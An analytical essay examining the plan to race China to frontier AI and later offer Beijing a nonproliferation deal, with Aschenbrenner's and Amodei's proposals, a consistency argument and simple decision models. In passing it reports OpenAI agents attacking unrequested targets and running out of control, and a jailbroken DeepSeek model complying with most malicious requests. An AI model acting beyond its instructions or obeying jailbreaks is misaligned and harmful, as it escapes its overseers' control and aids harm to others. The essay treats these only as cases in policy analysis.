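# Racing China on AI now and expecting a deal later: whether the two assumptions fit together

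## The plan to take the lead and then offer China a deal

Some American proposals for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have two steps. The United States, usually with allied democracies, first builds a clear lead over China in the technology. It then offers Beijing a deal in which China gets a share of the benefits and some guarantee of its security, and in exchange stops trying to build the most capable systems for itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published the first of the plan's two founding statements in June 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published the second that October. Neither version is the policy of any government, but Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, wrote in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacks the idea, that it was already gaining ground among national security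 and technology people in the US and allied countries.

### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. The frontier moves quickly. Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Strategists are mostly thinking about more distant stages of AI. RAND Europe (2025), the European arm of the American research institute RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence is the next stage, when AI surpasses the best human minds in every field.

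A developer trains a frontier model by running calculations for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. It needs more of these chips to serve the model to users and to run the experiments that lead to the next one. Researchers can change countries and published methods can cross borders in a day, but advanced chips come from very few factories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) places most AI chip fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, and RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* counts Japan among the allies that control key inputs to the supply chain. Washington and its allies therefore have leverage over chips that they do not have over talent or electricity. They use it through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or access to them abroad.

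Chips are more of a bottleneck for China than for the United States. Aschenbrenner forecast that power, not chips, would constrain the American build-out, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists this among the essay's main technical predictions. Power is less of a problem for China, which Aschenbrenner estimated had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He was not confident that a chip shortage would stop China, because he thought it could make do with somewhat older designs if it produced enough of them.

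### Why some Americans see a contest

The two-step plan rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research. From then on, the leader's systems will improve faster than the follower's, so even a small gap will widen. The leader will also use those systems to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, tightly coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. A state that had all this could neutralise its rivals with little harm to itself. A decisive lead is an advantage on this scale, so large that the trailing side cannot expect to catch up or to resist militarily.

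People who hold this belief naturally see AI development as a race with a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) says that American national security circles see a sprint to AGI that will be decided in the next few years. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of strategic interactions between two main players, the United States and China, using a method from the game theory of early nuclear strategy. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urge Washington to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" at the frontier.

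Some researchers, including some at RAND, doubt that the race will be a sprint. The RAND paper on the "right" race predicts a marathon, which countries win by spreading AI through their economies. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, agree that AI will sort strong nations from weak ones but suspect that this may take longer than enthusiasts claim. If they are right, there may never be a day when one side has clearly won, and waiting for one before offering China a deal would mean a long delay. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous contest that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe.

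A more basic objection to racing is that a close race tempts both sides to skimp on precautions, which adds to catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or escapes human control, by accident or misuse. Tegmark acknowledges that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that humans could lose control of AI, though unlike him, they predict that this will not happen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a report on Amodei's January 2026 sequel to his 2024 essay, ranks Amodei among the industry's most vocal leaders on AI risk. The usual argument for going faster despite such worries is that stopping would achieve nothing, because the other side would carry on. *Against Coercion* (2026) finds that military and political leaders reason this way, believing that if their country does not develop the most advanced systems first, its adversaries will.

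### Aschenbrenner's offer to a beaten rival

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, covers the offer to China in only a few sentences. In the longer argument leading up to it, he says that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the technical edge with which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war in 1991. He believes such a lead would probably be enough to take out a rival's nuclear forces.

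He also wants the lead for safety reasons. He argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin and would rush ahead for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could use some of that time, for instance, to delay for six months at a critical point and become more certain that it could control its systems. He doubts that a treaty could provide the same margin while the race is tight.

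In the passage, which Amadori and colleagues reproduce, the United States would offer China the deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". It would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and it would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would get "a regime of nonproliferation, safety norms, and a semblance of stability". Nonproliferation here means, as it does with nuclear weapons, that states without a dangerous technology agree not to acquire it.

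Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to negotiate because its leaders will know that they have lost. He wants a deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" by a nuclear-armed government, which might try to sabotage a rival's project while it still can if it sees the rival gaining a permanent lead. The terms are fairly generous because the United States would be offering them in exchange for its own safety during the most dangerous stretch of the race, as well as for Chinese restraint afterwards.

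### Amodei's entente

In the section on peace and governance in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI", his term for roughly what others call AGI, arrives. His "current guess" at the best way to gain that advantage is an "entente strategy".

Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment. The resulting advantage has to be clear, though Amodei allows that it may be temporary. The coalition uses it to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offers more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. He likens this to Atoms for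 Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

Amodei writes of "our worst adversaries", without naming China in the passage. The growing coalition gradually isolates them until they are better off accepting terms. They would then "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and to avoid fighting a stronger enemy. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved, meaning a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. He presents this as the optimistic case and warns that getting there will be very difficult.

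In a footnote, Amodei credits the name "entente" to the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that, by his account, lays out roughly the same strategy. The word is French for an understanding between states, and before the First World War it named the alignment of Britain, France and Russia. Tegmark attributes the label to Amodei and RAND together, and adds that other people privately call the plan "hegemony" or "crush China". RAND publishes authors who disagree with one another, so the plan shouldn't be taken as RAND's settled view. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), for example, proposes a strategy that puts avoiding disaster during the race first and is expressly not about winning it.

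In its general sense, an entente strategy is any plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to set terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans both fit this description, but the terms they offer differ.

| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the offer | The United States, leading an alliance of democracies | A coalition of democracies |
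| When | Once it is clear that the US will decisively win | To willing countries along the way; adversaries accept once isolation leaves them better off doing so |
| What China gets | Noninterference in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | "All the benefits" of powerful AI, and no fight with a superior enemy |
| What China gives up | Its own pursuit of superintelligence, and the freedom to ignore safety norms | Competing with democracies; perhaps also its opposition to their promotion of democracy |
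| What happens if it refuses | No stated penalty, but it faces a rival with overwhelming military power | It stays isolated, goes without the benefits and faces a militarily superior coalition |

The two men disagree most about China's internal politics. Aschenbrenner would let the Communist Party run its own affairs. Amodei hopes democracies will use their superior AI to offer channels of information that autocracies are technically unable to block. He imagines giving every dissident an AI counterpart of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. A Chinese official would probably see that as interference.

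It is also unclear what China would have to concede. Amodei wants adversaries to take "the same bargain as the rest of the world", which requires countries to support the promotion of democracy. If that condition applies to Beijing too, the Party would have to give up much more than frontier AI. But when Amodei explains the bargain, he mentions only giving up the competition, so a milder reading is possible, and that is the reading on which the later deal has some chance.

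### What the offers leave open

The largest gap in both plans is that neither offer includes an American promise to stop. The nuclear bargain that both men take as a model let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and Amodei's hope of turning a lead into a "durable advantage" suggests that the coalition would keep building. On that reading, China would stop while the United States continued, and the American lead would grow for as long as the deal held. Aschenbrenner does leave room for American pauses, but Washington would decide when they began and ended. The Chinese government could reasonably judge a freeze on both sides very differently from a freeze on its side only, and neither man makes clear which he is offering.

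The plan's timing is also imprecise. Someone has to decide that the US "will decisively win", and Beijing has to reach the same conclusion, or the main reason Aschenbrenner gives for its acceptance no longer holds. The two governments might disagree, and even Americans dispute the size of the lead. In the Hoover Institution edition of their paper, Zelikow and his co-authors call the widespread belief that the US is far ahead too complacent.

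Neither man specifies which benefits would be shared. New medicines and cheaper goods would be simple to share, but if China received only these, it would depend on the supplier's goodwill. Access to the AI systems that produced them would be worth far more to China. It would also be far riskier for the side granting it, because the same systems might help design weapons or the next generation of AI, and sharing them could give away part of the lead that the arrangement depends on.

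*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a joint project of the United States and its allies. Members would have to tell one another when large training runs were due, how long they would last, and how much computing power and which data they would use. They could share some of this information with an adversary to reassure it. That would help China check on the United States, a need the 2024 essays neglect, but it would do little to help the United States check on China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes the strategy, lists how a national superintelligence project is supposed to end as an open research problem. It suggests that aiming at one specific strategic capability might be much safer than building superintelligence first and working out afterwards how to turn it into power.

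The first step is far from complete. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, gained support or were on course. But contrary to the political forecasts, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and the US had loosened its export controls.

Still, the case for racing does not depend on the coalition already being in place. One commenter under Tegmark's post wrote that the United States should try in good faith to cooperate, but that China might turn out to be rushing towards AGI with much worse safety plans than America's. In that case, the commenter argued, the United States could either get there first, which is essentially the entente plan, or give up and hope that China changed course. Many people who accept the race think that this is already the situation. But the plan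 also needs that same reckless government to accept a deal later. If Beijing cares too little about the danger to restrain itself now, it is unclear why it would agree to restraint then.

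## The charge that the plan contradicts itself

Stated as fully as possible, the charge of inconsistency starts with two premises:

1. The United States must race, because Beijing is indifferent to catastrophe and so will not hold back from building the most capable AI.
2. Once the United States has clearly won, Beijing will agree to hold back.

These two do not conflict yet. One is about the present and the other about the future, and governments often accept later what they refuse now. A critic who wants a contradiction has to add a premise that ties restraint to concern about safety:

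3. A state gives up frontier AI only if it values safety.

Risk indifference means a government gives catastrophic AI risk no weight in its decisions. If the third premise is true, such a government will never give up frontier AI, so the later deal cannot happen unless its attitude changes first.

Supporters of the plan can reply that the third premise is false. A factory owner who doesn't care about the river will still stop polluting it if the fine is high enough, or if someone pays him to stop. A government could likewise trade away its AI programme for money or security without any view on safety. Such a trade is logically possible, but whether China would make one after losing the race is a separate question.

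However, a supporter who gives this reply has already used the third premise to get from "Beijing is indifferent" to "Beijing will not hold back". If money or pressure can win restraint from a government that doesn't care about safety, then Beijing's indifference does not show that it will keep building, and Washington ought to find out what would win that restraint before deciding to race. In its strongest form, the charge is that anyone who argues for racing because Beijing is indifferent needs the third premise to justify racing now and has to drop it to expect a deal later.

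A careful supporter can avoid the contradiction by saying that Beijing's indifference prevents a deal only as long as China hopes to win and the United States has too little to offer or threaten. A decisive lead would change those conditions even if Beijing's attitude stayed the same. This position is consistent, but it depends little on indifference. The reason to race is now that no offer Washington could make today would be good enough, and that could be just as true if the Chinese government worried a great deal about AI.

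This form of the charge is a reconstruction, though some published criticisms sound like it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the AI industry to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accused him of "a deeper contradiction", but meant a different one, that Amodei warns AI may escape human control and then, when he turns to China, assumes the same systems will be obedient tools of the state. Falcucci, in a reader's letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* comes closest, remarking that Amodei's essay "assumes the laggard will not stop", but its main complaint is that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

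### Three arguments for racing

Some people who say that Beijing won't hold back mean that it does not care about catastrophe. The charge that the plan contradicts itself applies in full to their argument.

Others think that Beijing does care, or might, but that rivalry overrides its concern. Two governments can both fear a technology and still build it because each fears the other more. This argument doesn't depend on the third premise, since it explains why China is racing without assuming that China is indifferent. Its supporters can consistently expect a deal later, provided an American lead would remove whatever made rivalry outweigh caution. It might not, because if Beijing builds AI out of fear of American power, a larger American lead gives it more to fear. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently in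 second place. If he is right, the plan has a false premise, which is different from contradicting itself.

The argument from authoritarian power is that a one-party state in control of powerful AI would be dangerous, however carefully it built the systems. A very safety-conscious Communist Party might even be more dangerous, because its AI would reliably do what it was told. The charge of contradiction doesn't apply to this argument, which doesn't depend on whether China would restrain itself.

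The danger of an authoritarian government getting superintelligence cannot justify a race by itself, because a halt by both countries would also prevent it. Anyone who prefers racing to a mutual halt must also believe that a mutual halt is out of reach, and needs a separate reason for believing so, whether Chinese indifference, rivalry, or the difficulty of catching cheats.

The argument also fits badly with the terms of the later deal. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and someone who fears what the Party would do with AI to its own people has reason to object to that promise. The shared benefits would have to exclude anything useful for surveillance or policing, and somebody would have to verify that they did.

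### Aschenbrenner's two worried governments

Aschenbrenner does not rely on China being indifferent to AI. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He allows that the Party might decide AI threatens its rule and stifle it with regulation, but he wouldn't count on that.

Aschenbrenner's case against an early treaty assumes that both governments take the danger seriously. A government only starts to worry about superintelligence once it believes that superintelligence is coming. By then it will also believe that the technology decides which country leads economically and militarily, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up. The same belief therefore gives both governments reason to fear superintelligence and their strongest reason to race for it. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful"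 and points to the record of agreements on climate change, which he considers a much easier problem.

He fears breakout under a treaty, meaning a secret or sudden return to forbidden development by one of the parties. The arms control agreements of the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals but left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could have overturned the balance with a crash programme. He argues that an agreement to go down to zero warheads would be much more fragile, because the first party to cheat and build a few would dominate everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be fragile in the same way.

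Aschenbrenner can reject a treaty now and still expect one later because a large American lead would make breaking it far less tempting for China, whether or not China's leaders have come to care about safety. Suppose that a lead of D months is decisive, and that a country that cheats can make G months of progress before the other side notices and reacts. If the two countries are level when they sign, cheating wins whenever G is larger than D. Aschenbrenner thinks D could be a matter of months once AI speeds up AI research, so even a short secret programme would be worth the risk. If the United States is 24 months ahead when both sides stop, China would have to make up those 24 months and then gain another D months by cheating.

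The same calculation is less reassuring for China. If a two-year lead is already decisive, the United States could overpower China without cheating, so China would have to trust it not to use the advantage. Aschenbrenner also believed in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and start from there. This undermines his own solution, because such a theft would erase a two-year lead at once. The later deal would therefore depend on the labs' security.

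His pessimism about early treaties also depends on how governments compare the prize with the danger. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. The model has four possible outcomes:

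- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard sprints to catch up.

The model allows the harm from losing control to be greater than the value of winning. A government that believed this would have little reason to break out, since it would expect racing to do it more harm than good. Aschenbrenner assumes that both governments are worried but still think the prize is worth the gamble. He may well be right, but his essay gives little evidence for this beyond the climate treaties and some interwar arms agreements.

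### Amodei and Anthropic on China

Anthropic's public statements of 2025 treated the lead over China mainly as a matter of who would hold power and who had the chips. In its response to that year's AI summit in Paris, Anthropic listed the need for democracies to stay ahead, AI's risks and its economic effects as central topics for the next summit. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models, Amodei wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important" (quoted by ChinaTalk). Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. None of these points depends on what Beijing thinks about catastrophe.

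Amodei made a fuller case in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he listed the actors most likely to use AI to seize power. He put the Party first because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies competitive in AI came second, and AI companies were also on the list. He fears a state that no longer needs people to carry out its orders and so doesn't have to worry that they might refuse. He adds that this would be terrible even if no country conquered another, because each autocracy could lock in its rule at home.

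After this argument from authoritarian power, he turns to rivalry to explain why a mutual slowdown is not an option. If companies in democracies slowed down, he writes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Given the enormous economic and military value of AI and the lack of any real means of enforcement, he doesn't "see how we could possibly convince them to stop."

This is hard to reconcile with his essay of October 2024, in which he hoped that adversaries would eventually give up competing. AI will be no less valuable, economically or militarily, once the United States has won. The two essays are compatible if the lead itself provides the missing enforcement, since a coalition with overwhelming power and control of the chips could punish cheating. But Amodei may have changed his mind instead. In January he wrote of a coalition that could "contain" autocracies and limit their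 abuses of AI, and he wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Containment does not need Beijing's agreement, and if he no longer expects that agreement, the charge of inconsistency does not apply to him.

He makes one exception to his scepticism about cooperation. He thinks countries might agree to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." This is hard to reconcile with a belief that Beijing gives catastrophe no weight. It is also unclear why the exception should be so narrow, since a dictatorship presumably doesn't want to lose control of its AI either. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's coalition on similar grounds: a failure of control would harm members and outsiders alike.

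The likely answer is that a government can keep its AI from helping terrorists and lose almost nothing in the race, whereas slowing down gives up ground to its rival. Amodei reasoned this way again in September 2026, according to *Silly* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), a blog post that mocks him. He hoped that Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI for biological weapons, but expected a general speed limit to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives.

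Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, explains how the company would use a lead. It describes one future in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and another in which China is almost level. Anthropic writes that a lead is a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and that the prospects for working with China on safety are best when the American advantage is large. In the good scenario, Washington gains leverage to "incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. This is a milder version of the later deal because nobody gives up the frontier, and Anthropic explicitly rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won.

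Anthropic's paper also reports that a growing number of researchers in China's labs and policy circles worry about AI safety, but that this has not brought their labs' practices up to American standards. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

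These numbers show that the labs disclosed little and built weak safeguards, and perhaps that they were careless. They don't show what the Chinese government thinks, and Anthropic does not claim that Beijing is indifferent to safety. Anthropic attributes skimping on safety to the pressure of a close race, which companies in both countries feel.

That explanation should make Anthropic less sure that a lead would help. Even if American companies used the lead to be more careful, Chinese companies would be two years behind and might feel they had to hurry even more. A lead does improve the prospects for a deal by giving Washington things to trade, such as chips or access to models, but it doesn't obviously make anyone in China more cautious.

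### The limited slowdown of September 2026

By September, Amodei was arguing for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps: AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and the democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The steps don't have to happen strictly in that order, so his plan doesn't require an American victory before talks with China.

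The New Indian Express describes the third step as a ladder with four rungs, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. One of the upper rungs would bind both the United States and China to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei's model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles while the Cold War continued.

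Amodei also argues, Bauschard reports, that the democracies can slow down by themselves only by as much time as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. A one-year lead would allow at most a year of extra caution. He therefore wants to protect the lead while using it to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs tighter limits on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay.

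Amodei (2026) keeps this combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, where he asks Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

In June, Anthropic had set out its conditions for a halt in a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop "under the same conditions", and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A government can meet those conditions out of fear of its rivals as easily as out of concern for humanity. But the conditions are for a mutual halt, which the deals imagined in 2024 did not offer China.

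### Who argues from indifference

The September essay contains one sentence that sounds like the argument from indifference. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that projects associated with the Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risks that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend. The contrast makes US companies look more careful than they have been. Amodei's own essay describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he admits that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

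Even this sentence is a prediction about conduct. Chinese labs might run the risks because they don't care, or because they are behind and in a hurry. Amodei adds that even if they avoided the risks, China could still dominate democracies militarily. So his case for the lead would still hold if Beijing turned out to be extremely careful.

Senior American officials have argued for racing in terms of who comes first. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter." Someone who believes this would race against a cautious China as hard as against a reckless one. Chinese leaders may believe it too, in which case the losing side would have no obvious reason to accept a later deal that gives it only a share of the benefits.

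Commentators come closer to the argument from indifference. Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, observes that China "doesn't fret as much about AI as an existential threat to humanity" and asks why it would agree to slow down if it sees no crisis coming. He attributes this to expectations about timing rather than callousness. Chinese companies have less computing power and slower progress, so they think rapid self-improvement by AI is still a long way off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or help set off unrest. Chan does not conclude that America must race. He wants Americans to understand what China does fear, because he thinks cooperation will be impossible until they do.

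In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania is puzzled that a state so quick to suppress possible harms is not already slowing AI research. As an example of its caution, he cites the Chinese trailer for a video game, which blurred out smoking and dancing. His question is fair, but the lack of a slowdown could have several causes. A government would keep building if it didn't care about catastrophe, thought the danger was remote, or was afraid of falling further behind.

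Distrust of China is also a common reason for rejecting a treaty now. A Plebe's Site calls it "national suicide" to rely on an enemy's promise not to use AI for weapons, arguing that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power and that nobody outside its data centres could see a violation. Someone can hold this view without thinking Beijing is indifferent. But an American victory would not make it easier to see inside Chinese data centres, so anyone who rejects a treaty now because cheating would be invisible has to explain how Washington would police a later one. Controlling the supply of chips might be one way.

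### Whether concern could grow in time

Someone who does argue from indifference can also reply that Beijing may be indifferent today but worried in a few years, when AI is more powerful and its dangers are easier to see. The first two premises would then be true at different times, and the third could be true as well. Chan's account gives this reply some support. A government that thinks the danger is far off can change its mind when the danger comes closer, and he sees limited signs that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats more seriously.

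But the reply doesn't explain why the change should wait for an American victory. People become worried about AI because of what it can do and what goes wrong with it, and both can happen well before anyone has won. In January 2026, for example, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was writing that "We must slow the pace". He gave two reasons, neither of which had to do with the race being over: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had run out of control. Beijing may know less than he does about what happens inside American labs, but the incident with OpenAI's agents was public.

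The American lead could delay the change. If Chinese policymakers think the danger is remote partly because their own labs are short of computing power, export controls help keep it looking remote. China can still watch American systems improve, but that may make it fear falling behind rather than fear the technology itself. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected partners. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted in Anthropic's May paper, then complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. The analyst was afraid of being outgunned, and a government with that fear wants a comparable model of its own.

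The model described by The New Indian Express raises the same problem. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting during the leader's pause when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting its supply of chips does not change that belief. The newspaper complains that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The model is a simplification, and a laggard with too few chips may be unable to sprint even if it wants to. Still, if Washington is counting on Beijing to become more worried, it makes little sense to put most of its effort into measures that don't change Beijing's view of the danger.

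Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would reverse the order of the plan. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks fail and the Party seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing. The United States would therefore test Beijing's indifference before racing. A pause would use up part of the American lead, and Beijing could drag out the talks while its own labs caught up. Lifland accepts these drawbacks because he thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead could provide.

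Supporters of the two-step plan could answer that Beijing will be most worried when AI is most powerful, which they expect to be about when the American lead becomes decisive. Beijing's worry would then coincide with the American victory without being caused by it. The victory could still change how much China stands to gain by continuing to race, and that would matter even to a government that never came to care about safety.

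## The view that a losing China would accept without caring about safety

A government that never comes to care about safety might still prefer a deal to losing the race. This is the best defence of the two-step plan, and it relies only on self-interest. If China cannot win, continuing to race will use a great deal of money and electricity and still leave it second. Signing a deal would at least get it a share of the benefits and some protection from a much stronger enemy. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that China and other adversaries will know "their only option is to come to the table".

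Anyone who makes this defence still has to explain why the United States would offer anything to a rival it was about to beat, how good the offer would have to be, and why China would keep to the deal after signing it.

### Why a winning United States would still offer terms

Aschenbrenner's main answer is the danger of a standoff or a last-ditch attack, because a country can be sure of winning before it is safe from attack. In a footnote, he predicts a limited period in which rivals have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres, before the leader has missile defences or drone swarms that nobody else can counter.

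Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, reasons similarly in a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks a preventive attack is most likely when one country seems on course to win and become far more powerful. The leading country can discourage an attack by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or offering rewards such as shared technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage or hacking when the victim can't tell who did it, but a reward can help even then because it gives the rival less reason to attack.

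Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to the United States and that a last-ditch attack by China, which has nuclear weapons, would do it 200 in harm. If Washington sees a 10% chance of such an attack, its expected loss is 20. An offer that removed the danger would then be worth making if the United States gave up less than 20. Sharing medicines and cheaper goods might mean giving up much less than that.

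However, Mueller also points out that Beijing may not want to attack. China could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to copy their work quickly and put it to better use. In that case, the United States would gain less safety from the offer than Aschenbrenner hopes.

Aschenbrenner has another reason to want China inside an agreement. He fears that superintelligence will make new weapons of mass death cheap enough for rogue states and terrorists, and mentions North Korea's biological weapons programme. A defeated China that kept its own advanced AI outside any agreement could pass that AI on to others or fail to guard it. The United States would therefore gain from Chinese cooperation even if China no longer posed a military threat.

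As the American lead grows, China becomes less able to do the United States serious damage, so Washington has less reason to be generous in order to avoid an attack. The best time to make an offer would therefore be shortly before the lead is fully decisive. But the United States would have to keep its promises long afterwards, when it would have less to fear from breaking them.

In testimony to a House committee, Mark Beall (2025) proposed bargaining from strength without waiting for victory. He would tell Beijing that America "will out-compete you commercially and militarily", while staying open to narrow talks on superintelligence and to a deal if each side could verify it. His reason was that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Someone who believes this wants a deal for both countries' safety and has no need to wait until one of them has lost.

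### A simple model of Beijing's choice

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much China's acceptance depends on safety. In the model, Beijing compares what it expects from signing the deal with what it expects from racing on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | China's chance of winning if it races on | Varies |
| W | Value of winning | 100 |
| D | Value of the deal if the United States keeps it | 40 |
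| q | Beijing's trust that the United States will keep it, as a probability | 0.5 at first |
| K | Loss in a catastrophe | 100 |
| r | Risk of catastrophe that Beijing sees without the deal | Varies |
| s | Risk of catastrophe that Beijing sees with the deal | Varies |

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does signing a deal that the United States then breaks. Beijing accepts when

(1 − s) × q × D − s × K ≥ (1 − r) × p × W − r × K

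The left side is what China expects from signing. If there is no catastrophe, it gets the value of the deal multiplied by its trust in the deal, and if there is one, it loses K. The right side is the same calculation for racing on. Solving for p gives the highest chance of winning at which China would still sign:

p ≤ [(1 − s) × q × D + (r − s) × K] / [(1 − r) × W]

| Case | r | s | q | China signs if p is at most |
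|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing sees no danger | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Beijing sees some danger, which the deal doesn't change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The deal removes most of a large danger | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| The deal removes little of a large danger | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Beijing sees no danger but has more trust | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

In the first case, the deal would be worth 40 to China if the United States kept it. Beijing thinks there is an even chance of that, so the deal is worth 20. Racing is worth 100 multiplied by China's chance of winning, so China signs if that chance is 20% or less.

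### What an indifferent government would accept

In this model, a state may agree to give up frontier AI even if it is indifferent to catastrophe. If Aschenbrenner is right that China would know it had lost, its chance of winning, p, would be close to zero, and it would accept even a poor offer. With a 1% chance of winning, China would sign a deal it was 95% sure the United States would break, because a 5% chance of a deal worth 40 is worth 2, while racing is worth only 1.

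That result depends heavily on counting a lost race as 0. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that the country that comes second still gains something, because it can adopt AGI after the other has built it. If losing without a deal were worth 20 to China, a deal worth 20 would be no better than losing, so China would sign only if it had no chance of winning.

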